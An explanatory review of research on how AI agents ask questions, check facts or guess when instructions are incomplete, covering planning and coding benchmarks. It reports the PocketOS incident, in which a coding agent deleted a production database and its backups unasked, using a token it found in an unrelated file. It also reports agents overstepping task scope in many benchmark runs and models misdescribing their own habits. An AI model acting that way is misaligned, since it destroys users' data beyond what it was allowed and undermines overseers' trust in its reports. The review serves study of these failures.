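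These tests ended in March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. QuestBench also supplies the questions and doesn't test what a planner does with the answer.

### Minimax regret as the value of a fact

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and rostering nurses. The agent, a language model, receives a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, who can be a person or another language model, has a few more facts about the day. The agent can question the operator and run an optimization solver before it submits a plan. It is told that its initial plan will count, but it may revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

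The solver measures how much each hidden fact matters. It starts from the loss of a plan $x$, which is the fraction by which the plan's cost $f$ exceeds the lowest possible cost $z$ under the conditions $\theta$:

$$\ell(x;\theta)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{f(x;\theta)-z(\theta)}{|z(\theta)|}\right\}.$$

A plan that nobody could carry out is infeasible and has a loss of 1, the maximum.

An agent that hasn't asked about a fact doesn't know whether it faces the conditions without that fact, $\theta_0$, or with it, $\theta_1$. It still has to choose one plan. The value of the fact is the loss of the plan whose worse case is best:

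$$\Delta=\min_x\ \max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_1)\}.$$

This is the minimax regret, which Tang and colleagues take from a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. For the building plot, the calculation is short:

| Foundation | Loss if the ground is firm | Loss if the ground is soft | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow footings | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Piles | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Footings on soft ground cost 50, while piles would cost 18. The excess is 178% of the cost of piles, so the loss is capped at 1. Piles on firm ground cost 18 instead of 10, a loss of 0.8. Piles therefore have the smaller worst-case loss, and the regret is 0.8. If repairs cost 4 instead of 40, footings would be cheapest on any ground and the regret would be zero.

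Unlike the expected value of information, the regret doesn't depend on how likely soft ground is. It would still be 0.8 if only 2% of plots were soft, even though a survey would then no longer be worth its price. Regret measures how much a wrong assumption could hurt the plan, so it isn't enough to decide whether to ask a question when asking takes a lot of time or money. This is convenient for a benchmark, because nobody has to estimate the probability that a driver must be back early today.

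A fact can also make a plan more expensive without changing which plan is best. In a candy-blending task, using the correct price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the regret is zero. Using the correct price of maltose changes the best blend, and the regret is 0.093.

### Facts that only sound important

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. This doesn't change which plan is best, though it sounds just as important.

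Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin. An agent that goes through the vehicles one by one will learn both return times, while an agent that checks its draft plan for the vehicle that is short of time will ask about vehicle 1. If agents learn relevant facts much more often than twins, they are probably using the plan to choose their questions.

The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. The records for the same task leave out a rule that no passenger may ride for longer than 25 minutes. The rule has a regret of zero by itself, but 0.141 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. The regret for vehicle 1's return time instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007. A fact counts as relevant if either figure is above zero. An agent that misses a fact with a regret of 0.003 therefore loses as much credit for its questions as one that misses a fact with a regret of 0.8, although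 their plans will differ in quality.

### How the models did

The main test used a simulated operator. Each model also repeated every task with all the hidden facts provided, which shows how well it plans when nothing is missing.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible initial plans | Loss of initial plan | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
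| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible. For every model, the missing information added more to the loss than errors in modeling and solving did. The clearest exception among the task groups is DeepSeek's result on 17 large problems, where its loss was 0.59 even with every fact supplied.

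The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting an initial plan. GPT-6.1 Sol had the widest gap, 52% against 41%. GLM-5.3 Flash asked and learned almost nothing. Other tests have also found models asking too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 often asked more than it needed to, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

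The preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 large problems, which involve many named flights, ships or work orders. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these problems and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of their irrelevant twins. Each task has about six hidden facts, so 11 well-chosen questions could have covered them all.

The overall averages imply that on the other 26 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol learned about 62% of the relevant facts and 42% of the twins, a much clearer preference than on the large problems. But the comparison is weaker on those 26 tasks. In the large problems, a script writes relevant facts and twins from the same templates, whereas some irrelevant facts in the smaller tasks match less closely, such as the fact that a passenger called Peter has a companion. A model might ask about return times more often than about companions simply because dispatchers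 usually do.

Revision helped every model. The average loss after revision was between 0.42 and 0.62, and GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 although it asked almost no questions. A model learns from a rejection that something about the day is different, and often which part of the plan failed, so Tang and colleagues use the initial plan to judge how well a model asks.

### Why simulated users mislead

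Paying people to play the user in every test run is too expensive, so most benchmarks of this kind use a language model to simulate the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

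Simulated customers tend to give their full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might only write that they need help with a return. If the customer supplies a fact unprompted, the test can't measure whether the agent would have asked for it.

The bias can also work against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones on the benchmark's retail tasks. With real American customers, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five attempts. Part of the rise from 0% to 31% would appear in any repeat, because the agent will have failed some of those tasks five times through bad luck. Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing only the model that played the customer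 could change the agent's success rate by almost 9 percentage points.

For Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They compared these sessions with a default simulator, a language model given the hidden facts and the rules in a single prompt.

| Operator | Initial plan infeasible, facts hidden | Final plan infeasible, facts hidden | Initial plan infeasible, all facts given |
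|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Default simulator | 48.5% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The agent's first attempts looked worse with the simulator than with people, but its final plans looked slightly better. One reason for the better final plans is that the simulator's replies to a wrong plan usually included the fact needed to correct it, so the agent could usually repair the plan without asking anything. The simulator left that fact out of 7% of such replies, while people left it out of 43%, often saying only that the plan was wrong.

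Tang and colleagues then built a second simulator, CalOp, which chooses each kind of reply according to how often the human operators used it. When a plan is wrong, 48% of its replies leave out the fact that would correct it. Across eleven measures of reply style, CalOp differs from people about half as much, on average, as the default simulator does. The agent ended up with a feasible plan about 92% of the time with both CalOp and people.

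The benchmark scores initial plans, but this check covers final ones. That gap matters because CalOp supplied the answers for the main results. In another run with DeepSeek, on almost the same tasks as the human sessions, 16 of 24 initial plans were infeasible with CalOp, about twice the share with people. The solver and some other settings had also changed between the two experiments, so CalOp may not explain all of the difference. Still, it seems likely that fewer initial plans would have been infeasible with people than the 58% to 98% in the main test.

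### Which results hold up

These percentages also don't estimate how often ordinary requests lead to unworkable plans, because Tang and colleagues wanted tasks in which an agent couldn't do well without asking. They wrote the hidden facts themselves and checked whether a plan based on the records alone could still be optimal.

The rules also let the operator answer only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" Without this rule, one question could reveal every hidden fact. Other tests have similar restrictions. The game in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) allows only yes-or-no answers, because players could otherwise ask where all the ships are.

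Such rules are reasonable for testing whether a model can work out what to ask. But a real dispatcher asked whether anything is different today might well mention that a driver has to be back by 10:00. So a model with a low score is poor at choosing specific questions, but it might still get the information by asking an open one. Open questions are less useful for the building plot, because the owner may not know that the ground matters.

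The human operators read the hidden facts from notes rather than knowing them from work as dispatchers or head nurses. They could also see whether a plan would work and get hints about which note a question concerned. Even the human sessions therefore only approximate asking an expert. An experienced dispatcher, for example, might volunteer more, or might forget that an outsider doesn't know an unwritten rule.

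Each model did each task once in each condition, and the paper's confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between repeated runs. The difference between Gemini's loss of 0.80 and DeepSeek's 0.82 is therefore meaningless. The general preference for relevant facts is also uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol's intervals for relevant facts (42% to 63%) and twins (30% to 53%) overlap, and the paper gives no interval for the difference. Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, and three of their four models are "Flash" versions, which usually means smaller and cheaper.

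The effect of hiding the facts is much too large for these problems to explain. Loss rose sharply for all four models, from 0.03 to 0.60 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and DeepSeek's plans also failed far more often when human operators held the facts. We can be fairly confident that these models often plan well from complete information but fail to obtain it by asking specific questions. On the large problems, they also show no sign of asking about relevant facts more often than twins, though that result comes from three models and 17 tasks.

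*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) independently found a similar result. It tested four models on 100 incomplete optimization requests, which might not mention, for example, whether a courier has to return to the starting point. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, asked about all the important missing facts in 58% of runs. This test also used a simulated user and gave no credit for catch-all questions, but it had five runs per case, and human annotators checked which facts mattered.

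Ge and colleagues also found that a model can improve by keeping a list of open gaps and tying each question to one of them. When the questions came with suggested answers, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of complete runs from 51% to 68%, but the model asked about ten questions per run instead of two or three. With free-form questions, the share rose only from 47% to 54%, and the model stopped asking too early in 41% of runs.

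Choosing questions better might reduce the number needed. Tang and colleagues suggest letting the solver rank possible questions, and older work does this using minimax regret. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that chooses the question that could reduce regret most and can stop once regret is acceptably low. In the ride-planning task, a solver could calculate that vehicle 1's return time matters and vehicle 2's doesn't, but the language model would first have to flag the recorded return times as possibly wrong.

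## Coding and operations agents given incomplete instructions

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code, so it can often check a fact without asking anyone. If a user says a database is unused and asks the agent to delete it, the agent can first list the programs connected to it, which takes seconds. The agent has to ask about facts that only people know, such as how many days of logs a company wants to keep.

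Researchers know more about this problem in software than in other fields, partly because so many agents work there. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made through the company's public interface. Software also suits experiments because researchers can restore the same starting state as often as they like, change one sentence of the instruction and compare the resulting files. Agents also work on live systems, where some mistakes are permanent. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of about a million.

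### Facts that the agent can't look up

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some tasks lack a value, such as one that asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", or contain contradictory statements about what administrators may do.

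The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. A task also qualified only if the reference models succeeded at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one of them succeeded close to 90% of the time when given all the missing facts.

The agent can ask questions of a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with a list of facts missing from the task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that fact. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". As in Ask2Decide, broad questions get the agent no information.

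The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

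These success rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent needs every missing fact to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it had an independent 61% chance of obtaining each one, it would get all four in $0.61^4\approx0.14$ of its attempts, and at least once in three attempts with probability

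$$1-0.86^3\approx0.36.$$

That is close to the 39.3% in the table, so a model can find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks.

GPT-5.3-Codex failed because it asked too few questions. It averaged about one per database task and obtained 14% of the missing facts, although 55% of its questions targeted a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and obtained 59% of the facts, but only 36% of its questions targeted a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained about the same share of the facts with 4.5 questions per task, 54% of which targeted a gap. On the software tasks, none of the four models obtained more than about 36% of the facts.

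The later GPT-5.5 obtained 55% of the missing facts in the software tasks and solved 32% of the tasks, compared with 27% and 1% for GPT-5.4. Even GPT-5.5 is older than today's leading models, so the figures in the table probably understate what current agents can do.

Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, the share of missing facts it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. A planner that lists its unknowns only once, before looking at anything, would therefore miss most of them.

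Agents also made mistakes that asking questions would not have prevented. According to the notes for one task, a column called "economic_resilience" didn't exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 used it in its query anyway.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end it also received the share of gaps it had found, so each new one was worth another 0.25 in a task with four. A question with probability $p$ of finding a new gap then raises the expected reward if

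$$0.55p>0.1(1-p),$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 15%. After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more of the 30 test tasks in each field. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and the reverse. The low price of a useless question suits a benchmark in which every missing fact is essential, but a company whose engineers have to answer the questions might want to set it higher.

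### How much the answers help

*LHAW*, which like HiL-Bench comes from Scale AI, starts from tasks that models can already do and deletes one or two details from each, such as part of the goal, a constraint, the data to use or the background. The researchers ran agents on each shortened task to see whether the deletion mattered. They call a deletion outcome-critical if the agents always failed and benign if the agents reliably worked out the missing detail. The collection has 285 shortened tasks from three existing benchmarks.

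On 100 tasks that require an agent to combine various online tools, the models succeeded in at least one of three attempts this often:

| Model | Complete instructions | Details deleted | Details deleted, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

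Much of the drop from the first column to the second comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They used only tasks that the top three models in the table had each solved at least once, which explains the scores of 100%. Half of the shortened versions were outcome-critical, so agents had already failed them repeatedly. The table therefore doesn't show how often a missing detail makes ordinary work fail. The benefit of asking is more informative. Asking raised scores by 21 to 32 percentage points, but no model got back to its original score.

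Letting a model ask questions helps only if it asks them. On shortened software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. How a detail is left out also seems to matter. Replacing a file's name with "the file" could mislead agents more than deleting the name, perhaps because agents are more likely to ask when information is obviously missing.

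The researchers also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the instructions described someone waiting to answer questions, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than when it could not ask. When the instructions described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions added about half as many points per question as the first 124, which suggests that the model can to some extent select the questions that matter.

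*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used 163 real software requests in their original wording, rather than requests from which researchers had removed details. The researchers reconstructed what each request left unstated, an average of 4.5 requirements. One request, for example, asks for a fix to how a program imports one type of file and doesn't mention that another type must keep its current behavior. Agents running newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Failure to work out unstated requirements was the main problem in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. Some of these requirements may have been impossible for the agents to infer, since the researchers identified them using the finished code and the developers' discussion, which the agents did not have.

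### What agents change when they guess

An agent that runs a company's servers can do damage by guessing, whereas a failed programming task wastes some time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each task is worded in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts in total. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether they describe a contained system or a shared production system that customers or colleagues depend on. The simulated environment and the correct action are the same for every wording of a task.

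The agents worked without asking for permission before each action. Afterwards, software compared the system's state with its starting state to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. Ji and colleagues count either as overstepping.

| Agent software and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action | Asked a question |
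|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

The overstepping rates in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, exclude runs in which the agent took no action. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. For every combination in the table, this rate is still higher than the share of runs in which the agent did only what it should have done.

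Vague references to the object did the most harm. When the instruction identified the object exactly, agents that acted changed a wrong object about 10% of the time. This rose to 75% when the instruction said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted. Agents asked more often as the reference became vaguer, but not often enough to prevent the rise.

The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared one. If they had been weighing the effort of checking against the harm of a mistake, they should have acted clearly less often when the system was described as shared. However, only the wording changed between these runs, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing in both cases.

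Ji and colleagues recommend agent software with a built-in way to ask the user, though they didn't test a remedy. Their evidence is that Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in OpenCode. But it overstepped equally often in both, and did the right thing less often in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and dry runs (where the agent only describes what it would do), rather than harmful guesses. The two programs also differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't cover what the agent would have done with an answer.

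The experiment better supports another of the paper's recommendations, that users should name the exact object. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct when the instruction named the object and 8.6% when the instruction was vaguest. Users can follow this advice only if they know the name and realize that the agent needs it. The models were also mostly small, and larger ones might guess less often or more accurately.

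### The deletion of PocketOS's database

Ji and colleagues cite incidents in which agents built on Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor deleted real data. The fullest first-hand account is by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an incident on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

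The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, nor had it read Railway's documentation, which would at least have shown that the deletion was final. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about a volume another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes the documentation's description of the same command: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

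PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that the company later recovered the database.

We know what the agent believed only from what it wrote afterwards. A language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one, whether or not it describes what led to the command. But the command and its effect don't depend on that explanation, and checking the volume would have been useful whatever the agent believed.

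The check would also have been extremely cheap. Suppose it takes ten seconds and a wrong deletion costs thirty hours of work, or 108,000 seconds. If the check always reveals the mistake, it pays for itself whenever the chance of being wrong is above

$$\frac{10}{108{,}000}\approx0.01\%.$$

An agent that was 99.9% sure should still have checked.

Ji and colleagues present the incident as a case of an instruction that didn't enforce the intended scope. But the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The rule, as the agent quoted it, was about commands for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it didn't literally cover a storage volume. The agent still said it had broken the rule. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that services should require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself.

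Crane had also relied on an unchecked fact. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete volumes. He blames Railway for not warning him.

Deletions through Railway's programming interface used to take effect immediately, while customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to deletions through the interface, according to Abdelwahab. An agent can still delete a volume because of a wrong assumption, but the customer now has time to reverse it.

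### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Some agents ask for clarification in everyday use. Anthropic examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that the agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic also reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Press accounts sometimes use "twice as often" to mean this comparison instead. It appears in Anthropic's summary of the results, which is reproduced on the website of CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Cosmic, a software company, gives the figures as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it.

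Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. They also let it work without approving individual actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving each action in advance, which is adequate for faulty code but would have been too slow to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. Approving actions in advance may not be much of a safeguard either, since Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission requests.

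Claude Code also stopped for reasons other than a missing fact. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access, which the agent at PocketOS could have done. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In at least some of those cases, Claude Code had presumably carried on without a fact that the user knew. Claude sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying conversations for privacy reasons.

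A high rate of questions doesn't show that Claude Code asked the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect the figures. The usage data also don't list the facts that were missing in each session, so nobody can calculate what share of them Claude Code asked about.

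HiL-Bench lists the facts missing from each task, and the model that asked the most questions did not ask the best ones. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, while the other three models in the main comparison asked between 1.5 and 2.7. Only 26% of its questions targeted a missing fact, the lowest share of the four. It obtained 35% of the missing facts, slightly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked 2.7 questions per task.

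## Asking, checking, or proceeding on a stated assumption

Asking is only one way to deal with a missing fact. The planner for the plot could also order the survey, choose piles without finding out what the ground is like, or choose footings and note that nobody has checked the ground.

| Option | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Only a person knows the answer | Ask whether the owner wants a cellar |
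| Check the world | A record or measurement supplies the fact for less than it is worth | Survey the ground |
| Choose a plan that works either way | Finding out is slow or impossible, and the safe plan is affordable | Drive piles |
| Proceed on a flagged assumption | The step is easy to undo, and someone will read the note | Draw three bedrooms and say that the number is a guess |
| Proceed on an unflagged assumption | No likely value would change the plan much | Assume bricks of the standard size |
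| Stop | A mistake would be permanent, nobody can supply the fact, and no affordable plan avoids the risk | Don't dig where there may be a gas pipe that nobody can locate |

The best way to handle an unknown fact can change during a project. Wrongly assuming firm ground in a drawing might waste an afternoon's work, but once the builder pours the concrete, the same mistake can waste 40 afternoons.

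The choice depends on delay as well as the survey's price. Surveying first saves an average of 4.6 compared with driving piles on every plot. If waiting for the result would cost more than 4.6, the builder should drive piles without surveying, even though the survey itself costs only 1.

An agent can also easily ask someone who can't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a retry would charge those customers twice. The agent would learn this by reading the logs, but not by asking the user, who hasn't noticed it.

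### What agents do when information is missing

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, running each model three times per task. A language model played the user and held private facts about the situation. The agents could question this user, search the web and run code. Another language model then read each record, found the first missing fact that could change the result, and gave the agent's response one of five labels:

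- It asks and waits for the answer.
- It gives an answer that depends on the fact, and asks about the fact as well.
- It proceeds on an assumption and says so.
- It proceeds on an assumption and treats it as established.
- It leaves out the part that depends on the fact, without explaining why.

None of the labels covers looking the fact up or choosing a plan that works either way, although the benchmark records web searches separately. In one of the paper's examples, a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use. Claude asked which device it was, while GPT chose a plan that works either way by giving instructions for several devices.

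Across 14 of the models, agents proceeded on a flagged assumption in 35.5% of cases on average. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to do this. Qwen and Google's models often filled in the missing fact without asking or saying so, so a user who has no car could end up following a travel plan that requires one. Agents seem to rarely leave out the part of the plan that depends on the missing fact. In two of Google's Gemma models, this was the least common response, at 1.6% of all labels.

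The models' descriptions of their own habits were unreliable. In a questionnaire about their typical behavior, they chose the flagged assumption 62.1% of the time, compared with the observed 35.5%. In 91.4% of answers, they said they ask questions both before and after delivering a first result, but they did so in only 15.9% of cases. A developer who wants to know how an agent handles missing facts therefore needs to observe it on actual tasks.

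Instructions can change how often an agent asks. Song and colleagues told the two Gemma models to ask a question before their first answer and another after it. The share of runs in which they did so rose from about 6% to 53% in the larger model and 62% in the smaller one. This result doesn't show whether the questions were useful.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. Across all behaviors in the benchmark, the labeling model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time, but the annotators were unanimous on only 47% of labels. The broad contrast between model families is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

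### Choosing between the user and the world

An agent that notices it is missing a fact still has to work out where to find it. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Li and colleagues found that the answer was in the environment rather than with the customer in nearly nine out of ten uncertain steps. The largest group, about a third of all uncertain steps, involved identifying the right customer, order or reservation. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up.

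Their system decides where to look before every step:

1. A language model proposes five interpretations of what the user wants.
2. For each interpretation, it suggests four possible next actions.
3. It then scores every suggested action under every interpretation, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each of the five.
4. The software measures how much the five distributions disagree, and how much doubt remains within each of them.

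With $p_k$ for the distribution under interpretation $k$, $\bar p$ for the average of the $K$ distributions and $H$ for entropy, the two measures add up to the total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{remaining doubt}}.$$

If the disagreement is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. If the disagreement is 0.25 or less but the remaining doubt is above 0.20, the agent checks the world. Otherwise it acts.

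Suppose the owner of the plot has asked for "a small building", which could mean a shed or a guest house. If the planner would certainly choose footings for a shed and piles for a guest house, all the uncertainty is disagreement between the two readings, and the planner should ask the owner. If it is equally unsure whether to choose footings or piles for either building, all the uncertainty is remaining doubt, and it should order the survey.

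This is the same split as for the two geological maps, with interpretations of the goal in place of the maps. The paper confusingly calls the disagreement aleatoric and the remaining doubt epistemic. Both are epistemic in the usual sense, because an answer or a lookup would remove them.

On 240 steps from airline tasks, the rule chose between asking, checking and acting with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, of 74%. A model that simply picked one of the three scored 54%. Thresholds set for one model don't work as well for another. For GLM-4-32B, setting new thresholds raised the success rate from 33.3% to 37.0%. The rule also requires about 30 model calls per step.

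The rule doesn't catch confident guesses. If the model suggests "pour footings" every time, under every interpretation, both measures are zero and the agent proceeds even though the ground hasn't been surveyed. The rule also ignores how much effort a check takes and whether the next action can be undone. These omissions matter less in τ-bench, where checking means a quick lookup, than on a building site.

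### Choosing the question

Once the agent knows whom to ask, it needs a useful question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write such questions. After each of the agent's tool calls in τ-bench, the small model either produces a question for the customer or produces none.

The training reward measures how much an exchange helps the model to predict what the customer really wants. Researchers know the customer's true goal during training, written as a text of $L$ pieces $g_1,\dots,g_L$. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer, the reward is

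$$R=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(g_j\mid x,Q,A,g_{<j})-\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(g_j\mid x,g_{<j}),$$

where $g_{<j}$ stands for the pieces before $g_j$. Say the model gives each piece of the goal a probability of 0.5 before the exchange. If the answer raises that to 0.6, the reward is $\ln(0.6/0.5)\approx0.18$. If the exchange is a distraction and lowers it to 0.48, the reward is about −0.04. Silence earns exactly zero, so the model should learn to ask only when it expects the answer to help.

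During training, the simulated customer reveals facts only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had also revealed them in reply to vague questions, the model could have earned the reward by asking something like "can you tell me more?"

Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five agents. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 additional steps. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on 50 airline tasks and 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks, which means each agent completed, on average, fewer than three more tasks in each group.

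For an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the trained questioner raised success from 15.4% without questions to 17.8%. When training instead rewarded questions that another language model rated highly, success fell to 13.2%, which was worse than not asking. The same agent succeeded only 18% of the time when it received the customer's full intentions at the start, so most of its failures had little to do with missing information.

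The reward also encourages questions about details that don't affect the plan. If the owner's goal includes green window frames, a question about colors makes the goal easier to predict but doesn't help choose a foundation. When the planner is choosing between footings and piles, a reward based on the value of information would be zero for that question.

Li and colleagues use the same reward for questions to the user, but they reward a check on the world if its result makes the next action in a reference solution easier to predict. This comes closer to measuring whether a fact would change the plan, though it treats one recorded solution as correct when others might work too.

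They tested the complete system and several reduced versions with a Qwen3-8B agent:

| Version | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Added checks only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Added questions only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Both, with a model choosing directly | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
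| Both, with the entropy rule | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

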